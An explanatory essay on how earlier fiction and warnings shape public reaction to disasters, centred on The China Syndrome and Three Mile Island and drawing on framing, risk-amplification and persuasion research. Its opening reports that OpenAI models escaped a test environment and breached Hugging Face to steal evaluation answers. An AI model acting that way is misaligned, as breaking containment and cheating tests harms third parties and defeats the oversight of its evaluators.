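# Foretold disasters: how fiction and prior warnings shape public reaction, from Three Mile Island to AI

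## What can an earlier story do to the reaction when disaster strikes?

A foretold disaster is one that closely resembles an earlier public fiction, warning or exercise. *The China Syndrome*, an American thriller about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear power plant, reached cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial meltdown. On 21 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison explained in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that a model had broken out of its test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

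Both events seemed to follow stories that many people already knew when the news came. Research on how knowing such a story affects people's reactions is spread across political science, communication studies and the psychology of risk, and each field uses its own terms.

### Focusing events, priming and frames

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how governments come to work on some problems and not others. Kingdon argued that statistics alone rarely get officials to attend to a problem. It usually also takes a crisis, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this concept was too broad. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, had already offered a narrower definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021)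 treats as standard. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals the possibility of future harm to it, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because many disasters change no agenda and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. Slow disasters fit the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues don't count COVID-19 as a focusing event, partly because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. They also note that officials gain when they can call an event unforeseeable, since people then blame chance instead of them. A well-known earlier film or report about the same event should make that defence harder. A foretold disaster may therefore change the argument about blame even if it causes no more alarm.

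Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) explain in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* that people tend to judge by the considerations they recall most easily, and that news coverage changes which considerations those are. This effect is called priming. For example, a public that has watched weeks of stories about crime will judge its leaders on how they handle crime. Cultural priming extends the idea from news to stories of every kind. Earlier stories affect which ideas come to mind and seem relevant when an event occurs.

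A frame is a way of presenting an event. According to Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. A thriller about a corporate cover-up does at least the first three. Wording alone can have a large effect. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer programme attracted 72 percent of people when they were told it would "save 200", but only 22 percent when they were told that "400 people will die" under it.

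Scheufele and Tewksbury note that a frame will fail if it relies on a concept that the audience does not have in memory and the news story does not supply. An earlier story can prime the audience by putting that concept in memory in advance. Entman observes that even one passing mention can carry great weight if it fits what the audience already believes. A reporter covering a reactor accident in April 1979 could name a film instead of explaining what a cover-up at a nuclear plant might look like.

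### Fiction, warnings and exercises

Earlier stories include fiction and expert warnings, which work quite differently. Fiction has the largest audience and the weakest claim to truth. A film's makers do not claim that its events will happen, and they ask only for viewers' attention. Experts who publish a warning claim that a disaster could happen, often giving a probability, and they want a regulator, a company or a legislature to spend money or forbid something. Few people read these warnings, and some of those who do have reasons to resist them.

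An official exercise, such as the simulated hurricane that Louisiana emergency managers worked through in 2004, reaches even fewer people. Its designers claim only that the scenario is plausible enough to be worth practising. But the participants have to make decisions, and when they find gaps in the plan, they are supposed to go home and close them. Based on these differences alone, one would expect an exercise to improve preparation without affecting the public's feelings, and a film to do the opposite.

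A story can also come with an explicit warning. In 1886 the English journalist W. T. Stead, who died on the *Titanic* in 1912, published a short story about a mail steamer that sinks in mid-Atlantic. In an editorial note, he warned people who could have bought more lifeboats that this was just what would happen if owners sent liners to sea without enough of them.

### Amplification, discounting, misdirection

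The earlier story can push the reaction in at least three directions. One is amplification, in which the story makes people take an event more seriously than they would from its direct harm alone. The fullest account of how this might happen is *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), a paper on why events that experts rate as minor sometimes have enormous consequences. In this account, information about the event first passes through "stations", such as scientists, agencies, news media, activists and friends, each of which strengthens some parts of the message and drops others. Society then responds, and the response has its own effects, which spread like ripples from a stone. For example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese,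 including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

Four properties of information matter in this scheme: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and the symbols attached to it. An earlier film bears most directly on drama and symbols. It can also affect what Kasperson and colleagues call imaginability. Heavy coverage stirs latent fears and widens the range of failures people can picture, and a film has already shown them one such failure.

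Kasperson and colleagues use "amplification" for both the strengthening and the weakening of signals, and "attenuation" for weakening alone, as with indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. They don't regard a strong public reaction as a mistake. They reject the idea of a "true" risk that the public distorts, and suggest that amplification can correct technical assessments that count deaths but leave out other consequences such as lost trust and liability.

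The opposite outcome is discounting, where the earlier story makes people dismiss an event as fiction, exaggeration or old news. One proposed explanation is that people already think of the scenario as entertainment, so they see a real instance the same way. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports this as a common explanation for low public concern about AI takeover, but argues from the nuclear case that fiction can instead increase concern.

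Fatigue is another possible reason people might discount a disaster. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports a significant fall in Google searches about hurricanes during and after it. The proposed cause is that a flood of information, misinformation and political division left later events less able to hold attention. Six storms per period is a small sample, though, given how much hurricanes vary in strength and in where they land. If the fall was due to numbing, the numbing came from a different kind of disaster, so the result doesn't show that a story about hurricanes would make people ignore a real one. Repeated false alarms, which have their own research literature, are a third possible reason.

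In misdirection, an earlier story draws attention or preparation to the wrong version of the danger, so the public may be very worried but about the wrong thing. Entman explains that selecting some features of a situation leaves out others, and that what a frame omits can guide an audience as much as what it includes. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman notes, the news offered two remedies, either war now or sanctions now with war probably later. The frame left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and people who proposed it were unlikely to affect policy.

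Public worry can also influence experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency had to assess ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure although, as Kasperson and colleagues recount, it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source. Politicians, journalists and the public then heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air. The case involved no film, but it shows that a prevailing worry can skew a technical assessment before anyone outside the agency reads it, and a vivid enough story could presumably do the same.

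### Signal value and the trouble with familiarity

All three outcomes depend on what people think an accident means for the future. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic used the term "signal value" for how far people take an accident as evidence of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because everyone knows roughly how trains work and fail. Even a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody properly understands or controls the technology. Direct harm is then a poor guide to the reaction. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island*, the strength of public response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in different European countries bore no relation to how badly the radiation had affected them.

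Slovic's contrast between familiar, well-understood systems and unfamiliar ones is harder to apply when fiction is involved. A popular film would seem to make a technology more familiar, and if so, films about reactor accidents should have calmed people.

Earlier stories probably don't give people the kind of familiarity that calms them. People react calmly to train wrecks because they ride trains, nearly always without incident, not because they have seen many wrecks in films. Kasperson and colleagues attribute two effects to direct experience of a hazard. It makes the hazard easier to remember and imagine, which raises the sense of risk, but it also shows people how far the danger extends and how well they can manage it, which can lower the sense of risk. Fiction has plenty of the first effect and hardly any of the second, because thrillers rarely show uneventful shifts in a control room.

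Survey answers suggest that people can picture a nuclear catastrophe without knowing much about reactors. When researchers asked how many deaths nuclear power would cause in a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The government-sponsored Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about one in two million in a given year. That toll leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

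Still, a film can leave viewers feeling that they understand a technology, and that feeling may matter as much as actual understanding. People unsure how to respond to Three Mile Island turned to *The China Syndrome* as a guide to a technology they did not know, according to *TMI in Media*, a Bowdoin College course page. They were relying on one film's idea of a nuclear plant. A realistic thriller set in a present-day control room would tend to raise the signal value of a real accident, because it offers an explanation of why the accident is no fluke. A story about murderous robots in a distant future might lower it, because the real event looks nothing like the story, or because anyone who mentions the resemblance sounds silly. This is a guess about genre, but it would explain how people can argue in good faith that fiction both frightens the public and makes it complacent.

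### The stories that matched nothing

Any collection of foretold disasters is a biased sample. In 1898 the American writer Morgan Robertson published *Futility*, a novella in which the *Titan*, a supposedly unsinkable ship and the longest and fastest in the world, hits an iceberg in the North Atlantic and sinks. The *Titanic* did the same fourteen years later. At the end of 2022, Netflix released *White Noise*, a film in which a train crash sends a toxic cloud over a small town. In February 2023, a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The filmmakers had shot *White Noise* in Ohio, and some East Palestine residents were extras.

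Chance would produce striking coincidences like these. Suppose that writers write 1,000 stories about technological failure, and that each has one chance in 200 of resembling a later disaster closely enough for people to notice. About five would then match a disaster, and the probability of at least one match is above 99 percent, even if no writer had any foresight. The other 995 would be forgotten. On 18 May 1977 the American network CBS broadcast *Red Alert*, a television film in which a leak at a nuclear plant leads the computer to seal the containment area with 14 men inside. No accident like Three Mile Island followed that month, and the film is now little known.

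Hindsight bias also affects how people see the matches. Once they know how an event turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, and they look for what the old story got right. With *Futility*, they may also be reading a revised version. Robertson's novella was reissued after the Titanic sank, with a longer title and changes to details including the ship's displacement, so a fair comparison needs the 1898 text.

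The public reaction to a disaster may draw attention to an earlier story, rather than the story shaping the reaction. *Futility* can have had little effect on the reaction to the *Titanic*, since it became famous only after the shock of the sinking sent people looking for a precedent. People will look for a similar story after any disaster that causes a strong reaction, so a list of such pairs will make it look as though the stories caused the reactions. A film and a strong reaction can also share a cause. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, "runaway technology" and public accountability were already the prevailing frames for nuclear power when Three Mile Island happened. A studio that finances a thriller about reactors may be responding to the same unease.

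A better test would compare reactions to similar accidents with and without a famous story beforehand. American reactor accidents come close to providing one. Several between the 1950s and the early 1970s drew far less attention than Three Mile Island, as *Lessons from Three Mile Island* points out, even though some of them killed people. None of them came just after a film like *The China Syndrome*, which opened twelve days before Three Mile Island. But the film may not explain all of the difference, because by 1979 the country had also been through years of growing argument about nuclear safety, President Carter was trying to pass an energy policy, and the accident happened in a week with little other news.

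## What did The China Syndrome do to the reaction to Three Mile Island?

*The China Syndrome* took about five years to reach the screen, and its makers had different aims for it. Mike Gray, a documentary filmmaker and left-wing activist, began the project in 1973 or 1974 and researched it by visiting power plants and talking to nuclear engineers. According to *The Politics of Independence* (Krämer, 2013), a study of how the film came about, one producer rejected the script as "political sabotage of the nuclear power industry". Jane Fonda was separately planning a film about Karen Silkwood, a union activist at a plutonium plant who died in a car accident in 1974 while taking evidence about the plant's safety to a reporter. Columbia Pictures merged the two projects in 1977.

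Fonda's main target was corporate power. She and her husband, the politician Tom Hayden, campaigned for public control of large companies, and her film income helped pay for the campaign. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident, quotes Fonda describing the film as an attack on greed, not nuclear energy. Gray wrote privately that the film explained "the fundamental horrors of nuclear technology".

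In the finished film, Fonda plays Kimberly Wells, a television reporter who normally covers light stories such as singing telegrams. Wells is visiting a Californian nuclear plant when it nearly melts down. Jack Goodell, the control-room supervisor, discovers that the builders cut corners, but the utility ignores his warnings and tells the public that the incident was a routine malfunction. Goodell then takes over the control room with a guard's pistol, and an armed police squad kills him. The title is a joke that nuclear experts coined in the 1960s for an accident in which an overheated core melts through the plant's floor and supposedly keeps going towards China. A physics professor tells Wells that this could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. An engineer in the film, Greg Minor, shares his name with one of three real engineers who resigned from General Electric's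 nuclear division in 1976, calling nuclear power a "technological monster".

The nuclear industry began responding to the film before it opened. Weimberg's (1981) essay *The China Syndrome*, in the film journal *Jump Cut*, reports that a trade organisation sent press kits to nearly every film reviewer in the country. General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a Barbara Walters television special because Fonda talked about the film on it. The company said the film could "cause undue public concern", and Michael Douglas, the film's producer and co-star, pointed out that General Electric had not yet seen it (*'China Syndrome'*, The Harvard Crimson, 15 March 1979). About a week before the accident, the utility Carolina Power and Light reminded its newsletter's readers that the film, like all entertainment, required them to suspend disbelief, in a memo later reprinted in The Sun's *Truth Is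 Stranger*.

These attacks tied the industry's reputation to the claim that the story was far-fetched. Weimberg argues that the accident then destroyed the credibility of pro-nuclear scientists. If so, some of the influence credited to the film may have come from the campaign against it, which gave the public confident denials to remember when the accident happened two weeks later. The industry turned out to be right on one technical point. Its supporters had objected to the film's suggestion that an overheated core would inevitably melt its way out of the plant. At Three Mile Island, a large part of the core melted, but the steel vessel around it held.

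### Five days in Pennsylvania

At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The operators in the film make almost the same mistake. Misled by a stuck gauge needle, they let water out of a reactor that is already running short.

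Jack Herbein, vice president of Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, said at first that the accident was not serious, and a company spokesman said that there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, then announced that a meltdown was possible. Walker uses remarks from that week as chapter titles, with "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for Thursday and "Going to Hell in a Handbasket" for Friday. On Friday the governor of Pennsylvania announced an advisory evacuation, and more than 140,000 people eventually left, according to WHYY's *Three Mile Island accident was eerily foreshadowed by a Hollywood blockbuster days before*. Experts worried until Sunday that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

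Reporters immediately referred to the film in their coverage. *Time* wrote that the company's statements sounded as if they came from the film's script, and *Newsweek* ran images from the film alongside the news. According to Krämer, television and newspapers used the film's title, plot and pictures to explain what was happening at the plant. On the third day, a *New York Post* columnist wrote that the public believed Fonda more than the energy secretary. The accident took up 40 percent of evening news coverage during the first week, and Walter Cronkite of CBS told viewers that the world had "never known a day quite like today". In a report some months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the film's effect on public perceptions of the accident "immeasurable".

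Most of that effect must have come through the news, because relatively few people can have seen the film by then. WHYY puts its American takings at just over $51 million. At the average ticket price of the time, about $2.50, that is some 20 million tickets over the whole run, in a country of about 225 million people, and only a fraction of them had been sold by 28 March. The accident did not make the film an unusually big hit either. Columbia toned down its advertising and withdrew the film from some cinemas to avoid seeming to profit from the crisis, and Krämer finds that its earnings for the year were about normal for a Jane Fonda film of the period.

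The parallel with the film also favoured a cover-up as the explanation of the company's conduct. In the film, Goodell's employers know of a danger and hide it. Metropolitan Edison's spokesmen seem for much of the week not to have understood what was happening inside the reactor, and they withdrew reassuring statements as they learned more. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter set up, found that before the accident the company had consistently asserted that the plant was safe, but had also disclosed its difficulties in weekly press releases. Local journalists did not follow these up and often did not understand them. None of this clears the company, which in 1984 accepted a plea bargain in a criminal case over leak tests from before the accident. Still, the film was mildly misleading, because a reporter with it in mind would have been quick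 to see a cover-up where there was also a good deal of confusion.

### How far opinion moved

The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap (1994) collected three decades of American polls on nuclear power. Before the accident, about 60 percent of people supported building more plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, around 45 percent were on each side. Support recovered for a few months and then fell again, partly because the President's Commission report that autumn set off a second wave of coverage.

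In Harris polls, supporters of new nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point just after it, according to *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a Resources for the Future review of more than 40 polls. Their lead was back to 19 points in August. Opponents were ahead twice in October and November, but by January 1980 supporters led again by 12 points. In a Cambridge Reports poll, 42 percent of people said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had not affected their view, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*.

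Other answers hardly changed. In October 1978, and again by telephone in the week after the accident, Harris asked how safe nuclear plants were. The share answering "not so safe" rose by two points, to 30 percent. The share calling plants either very or somewhat safe also rose, from 64 to 67 percent, although fewer people chose "very safe". Both the film and the accident came between the two polls, so their combined effect on this question was tiny. One would expect a larger change if the film had frightened the country about reactors.

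The polls that did show alarm were about what the accident meant for the future and about the company. Depending on the wording, between 50 and 75 percent of people rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event. In the Washington area, about half thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. In Slovic's terms, the accident had high signal value. Resources also reports that majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison of concealing the danger. The film portrays its fictional utility the same way, but anyone who had followed the company's statements from Wednesday to Friday could have reached that conclusion without seeing the film.

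The false belief that a reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb clearly did not come from *The China Syndrome*. No such explosion happens in the film, and reactor fuel is far too weakly enriched to cause one. In a *New York Times* poll after the accident, 36 percent of people thought that it could produce a mushroom cloud. But Walker notes that in a 1975 Harris poll, 39 percent already believed that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion. The wording differed, but the fear seems to have been at least as common four years before the film. It came from Hiroshima and the bomb tests of the 1950s.

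### The doubts that came first

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear energy since 1945. They sorted the material into "packages", each with a central frame and the images and catchphrases that evoke it. For two decades one package had almost no competition. It presented nuclear power as progress and anyone who objected as afraid of the future.

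By 1979 this package had several rivals. Some critics argued that nuclear power cost too much, and others that solar energy and conservation made it unnecessary. In the "public accountability" package, the problem is companies that put profit before safety and officials who fail to control them. In the "runaway" package, the problem is the technology itself. People have made something they cannot control, like Frankenstein's monster or a genie let out of its bottle, and sooner or later they will suffer for it. The tone of this package is more resigned than rebellious, and it lends itself to grim jokes.

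*The China Syndrome* fits mainly within the public accountability frame. Weimberg points out that the film's backup systems prevent disaster while the staff stand by helplessly, and that the failures are those of a corrupt inspector and a company president. Coverage after the accident, however, drew on both the public accountability and runaway technology frames. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", which Big Think cites as a classic signal of runaway technology. The film's title and its line about Pennsylvania may have reinforced that frame, but it had been in use for years and editors could have thought of it without the film.

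The industry was also in trouble long before March 1979. American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973, but only 11 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. Walker mostly blames economics. The energy crisis of 1973 drove up the price of the utilities' other fuels, inflation made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecasters had expected. A year before the accident, *Business Week* wrote that the nuclear industry might collapse within ten years. The film and the accident therefore did not cause the shortage of new orders after 1979 by themselves.

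Public opinion before the film was mixed. In 1976, voters in seven states rejected limits on nuclear power, in California by two to one, and national polls still showed majorities in favour of expansion. But in 1978 Montana voters approved strict limits. When researchers in Oregon asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to rank 30 sources of risk, both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and handguns. In October 1978, a Harris poll found for the first time that a majority, 56 percent to 35, would oppose a plant in their own community. CBS and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after Three Mile Island and got almost the same result.

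Opponents of nuclear power already had a movement before the film came out. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of a planned plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The War Resisters League's *Classic Revisited* cites these arrests to argue that the film did not inspire the protests of 1979, which included a rally of 65,000 people in Washington in May. The film's star, Jane Fonda, did help the protests grow. That autumn she and Tom Hayden toured 52 cities to speak against corporate power, using nuclear energy as their chief example. Their first stop after a huge New York rally was Harrisburg, near Three Mile Island.

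### Accidents without a film

On 5 October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked coolant in Fermi 1, an experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, and some of its fuel melted. The national press barely covered it. Gamson and Modigliani take the lack of coverage as a sign of how completely the progress package dominated at the time. If reactors stood for progress, a damaged one was a technical setback for engineers to fix. The accident became widely known only after 1975, when John G. Fuller published *We Almost Lost Detroit*.

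The fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama received more publicity. On 22 March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle ignited some insulation, and the fire burned through control cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. It led to newspaper stories, investigations and new fire rules. Yet a Harris poll that August found 63 percent in favour of expanding nuclear power and 19 percent against. Later polls gave similar results.

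Neither accident affected the country as Three Mile Island did, but the lack of a film was only one difference, and others probably mattered more. The Browns Ferry fire was out in about seven hours, before most Americans had heard of it. Three Mile Island lasted for days, with an evacuation and a possible explosion. It also happened in a slow news week, at a place journalists could easily reach. Peter Sandman, who studied the press at the site for Columbia Journalism Review's *At Three Mile Island* (1979), later recalled that official sources were too reassuring while experts disagreed with one another. Such contradictions gave reporters a new story every day.

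The volume of coverage may explain much of the pattern in the polls. Allan Mazur, a social scientist quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), says that public opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the amount of reporting on them. Opposition to new nuclear plants rose in April 1979, eased over the summer as the accident left the headlines, and rose again in autumn when the President's Commission published its report. The report was enough to produce the autumn rise without a new film. The film could still have added to the spring coverage by giving editors a ready-made angle and a famous actor to feature.

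The film does not easily explain reactions abroad. According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden after the accident, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Canadians may well have seen the film, but few Swedes can have, because the accident happened less than a fortnight after the American opening. They could have read about it, though. The French result is surprising because 76 percent of people there considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

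### Changing the order of events

Weimberg tried to separate the effects of the film and the accident by imagining three alternatives. If Columbia had released the film after the accident, it would have been one more drama based on the news, like the many that followed Watergate. Weimberg thinks such films make corruption and accidents seem inevitable. If the film had come out and no accident had followed, it would have been an unusually topical thriller that the industry could dismiss as fiction. An accident without the film would have frightened people in Pennsylvania, but for everyone else it would have been another news item, with no more political effect than the New York blackout of 1977.

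Weimberg argues that the film and the accident reinforced each other because the film came first. A film stirs real emotion about something viewers know is invented, while the news reports something real that feels remote. People who had been afraid in the cinema, or had at least heard about the film, now learned that the fear was justified. They also learned that someone had foreseen the danger, which made it harder for the industry to present the accident as bad luck. If this is right, people only needed to know that the film had come first, which would explain how it could have shaped the reaction even though so few had seen it.

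Some of these imagined cases have rough equivalents in history. The popular book about the Fermi 1 accident came out nine years after it, and the polls of 1975 and 1976 give little sign that the book turned the public against reactors. *Red Alert*, a little-known television film of 1977, was not followed by an accident. Both cases fit Weimberg's predictions. The third does not, because a nuclear accident can change minds in a distant country without a film to prepare them. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) describes Americans as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed only after Chernobyl in 1986, which had no hit film just before it. Chernobyl was a far worse accident, and by then Americans also remembered Three Mile Island, but their reaction still counts against the claim that news alone leaves people unmoved.

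Measuring the film's effect directly would have required surveying people before it opened on 16 March, again before the accident on 28 March, and once more afterward, then comparing those who had seen it with those who had not. No such study appears to exist, and nobody had a reason to start one in time. Even that comparison would have been imperfect, because people who already distrusted nuclear power were probably more likely to see the film. Researchers have since run experiments with other disaster films, in which they could choose who watched.

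Without a study of that kind, the polls give only rough limits on the film's effect on public opinion. The film, the accident and the coverage together cut the lead for new plants by 25 points at first, and the lead was still 14 points smaller after nine months. If all three pushed opinion in the same direction, the film accounted for only part of that change, and probably a small part, given how little the belief that plants were unsafe changed. The film's influence on the first week's coverage is much better documented. It gave journalists a plot and pictures, and made a cover-up the obvious explanation when the company got its facts wrong.

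## Do experiments show that fiction changes what people believe about risk?

Nobody surveyed the audience of *The China Syndrome* before Three Mile Island, but researchers have measured the effects of other stories. Some randomly assigned people to read or watch a story or to go without it, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the story. Others surveyed people who had chosen to see a disaster film and who may already have differed from everyone else. The main studies of disaster films used this second method, so the evidence is weakest for these films, even though it would be most useful there.

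### How a story gets past disbelief

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave an influential account of how stories change beliefs. By "transportation" they mean absorption in a story, with attention, mental images and feelings all focused on its events. An absorbed reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly, loses touch with facts that contradict the story. Green and Brock build on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who suggested that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. Absorbed readers are unlikely to make that effort, so they tend to accept what the story implies about the world.

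Absorption may also make a story feel more like the reader's own experience. It can create strong feelings about the characters, whose beliefs and experiences then influence the reader more.

To test the theory, Green and Brock had students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. The students rated how absorbed they were and answered questions about the world, such as how often someone is stabbed to death at a mall in Ohio. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half thought violence was more common. They averaged 11.35 on two eight-option questions combined, against 10.26 for the rest, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. A repeat with 274 students found a gap of about 0.3.

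In another experiment, 69 students marked any passages in the story that seemed false to them. Readers who were more absorbed marked fewer, as would be expected if absorption weakens counter-argument. The sample was too small to show whether marking fewer passages also explained the change in their beliefs.

Green and Brock told some students that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was magazine fiction. In one experiment, they told a third group that it was a doctor's dream. These labels made almost no difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed. About a third of the students in that experiment were later wrong about whether the story was true, but the results were much the same among those who were right. If this holds for films, Carolina Power and Light's reminder that *The China Syndrome* was only entertainment probably had little effect.

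Green and Brock assigned the labels at random but did not control how absorbed the students became, so people who already thought the world was violent might have found a murder story more gripping. A side study of 50 people made this somewhat less likely, since their earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became. In a final experiment, with 258 students, Green and Brock told some readers to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. These readers became less absorbed and held the beliefs the story implied less strongly. This is the best causal evidence in the paper, but the story was about a starving boy on an iceberg who cannot bring himself to kill his dog, and the beliefs were about loyalty and friendship rather than risk.

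Realism seems to help a story absorb its readers. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man's college reunion, those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed. This would suggest that realistic thrillers absorb readers more than far-fetched ones, although absorption might just as well make a story seem realistic.

### Fiction as borrowed experience

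Transportation explains what happens while someone is reading or watching. A foretold disaster may come years later, so it also matters what people remember from the story and when they use it. In *Synthetic Experiences*, the political scientists Daniel and Musgrave (2017) proposed that people store fictional events in memory and draw on them much as they would their own experience. Few people have fought in a war or run a reactor, so when a real crisis comes, vivid episodes from a novel or film may be the closest thing to experience that they have.

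The theory covers officials as well as the public. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the editor of the journal that published the theory says fiction mixes with factual knowledge and crowds it out. This could produce any of the three outcomes. For example, a remembered film might make a danger feel real or give an official false confidence about how the danger will unfold.

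Daniel and Musgrave based their theory on existing psychology research, which has mixed findings. Green and Brock cite a 1985 study in which people seemed to store facts from a story separately from what they knew about the real world. They also cite a 1991 experiment in which readers of fiction absorbed even false general claims, such as that mental illness is contagious. Green and Brock's own experiments fit the second result better, because participants who forgot whether a story was labeled as true would have had trouble keeping it separate from their other knowledge.

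### Rebellion in the laboratory

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that fiction changes political attitudes, from three randomised experiments. Some participants read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a young woman fights a tyrannical government, while a control group saw nothing. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions are if people see a government as unjust.

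Across the three experiments, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated armed rebellion 27 on average, against 20 in the control group. They also gave higher ratings to violent protest (27 against 21) and damage to property (34 against 28). Ratings of civil disobedience barely differed, at 74 and 73, so the story did not make people approve more of all kinds of protest. It also did not reduce trust in politicians, as critics of dystopian fiction often fear. In the first experiment, the *Divergent* series, another story of young rebels, had similar effects. Jones and Paris put the increase at about eight percentage points in an article for Good Authority.

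The other two experiments tested rival explanations. In one, some participants watched violent scenes from *Fast and Furious*, which did not change their attitudes to political violence. In the other, some watched news coverage of protests in Thailand, with police using tear gas and water cannon. According to Brewminate's *How Dystopian Narratives Can Incite Real World Radicalism*, this also had little effect, even though the footage, like the fiction, showed brave citizens facing an unjust government.

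The pooled evidence that fiction changes attitudes, compared with seeing nothing, is much stronger than the evidence that it changes them more than news does. The experiment comparing *The Hunger Games* with real footage from Thailand had fewer than 100 people per group. The film raised approval of violent protest and of armed rebellion by only about five points over the control group, which could have been chance. Approval was six or seven points higher in the fiction group than in the Thai footage group, but those two groups also differed by chance in their party loyalties.

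These experiments also measured what people think is justified, which is different from what they expect to happen. Someone can finish *The Hunger Games* more sympathetic to rebels without thinking that tyranny is any more likely. Participants answered in the same session, so the results don't show whether the change lasted a week.

### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. More than 80 million people watched. Many people expected the film to turn the country against the arms race, and several research teams had questionnaires ready.

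*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a national telephone survey conducted on the evening the film was broadcast, which reached 510 people before the broadcast and 418 after it. The survey found no change in support for a mutual nuclear freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. With samples of that size, it could easily have missed a shift of less than about six percentage points. The one clear change was unexpected and favoured Ronald Reagan. Asked whether Reagan or his Democratic rival, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war, 47 percent declined to name either before the film and 58 percent declined after it.

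Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and surveyed the same people again afterwards. People now thought about nuclear war more, and their estimates of its probability had changed. They also rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less wish to survive it. Their mood was closer to depression than to anger, and they felt less able to make a difference. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

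Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and argument surrounding it, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The people the first team telephoned had already been exposed to the controversy by the evening of the broadcast, so if it had changed their minds, the "before" interviews were too late to detect the change. This explanation also fits Weimberg's suggestion that hearing about *The China Syndrome* was enough to affect how people saw the accident.

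The longer interval also makes the film's effect harder to isolate, because other events can change people's views over a few weeks. Powell writes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that the astronomer Carl Sagan was campaigning in the press at the time about the crop failures and cold that might follow a nuclear war. When watchers and non-watchers change together, the cause could be the film's publicity, Sagan's campaign or something else in the news.

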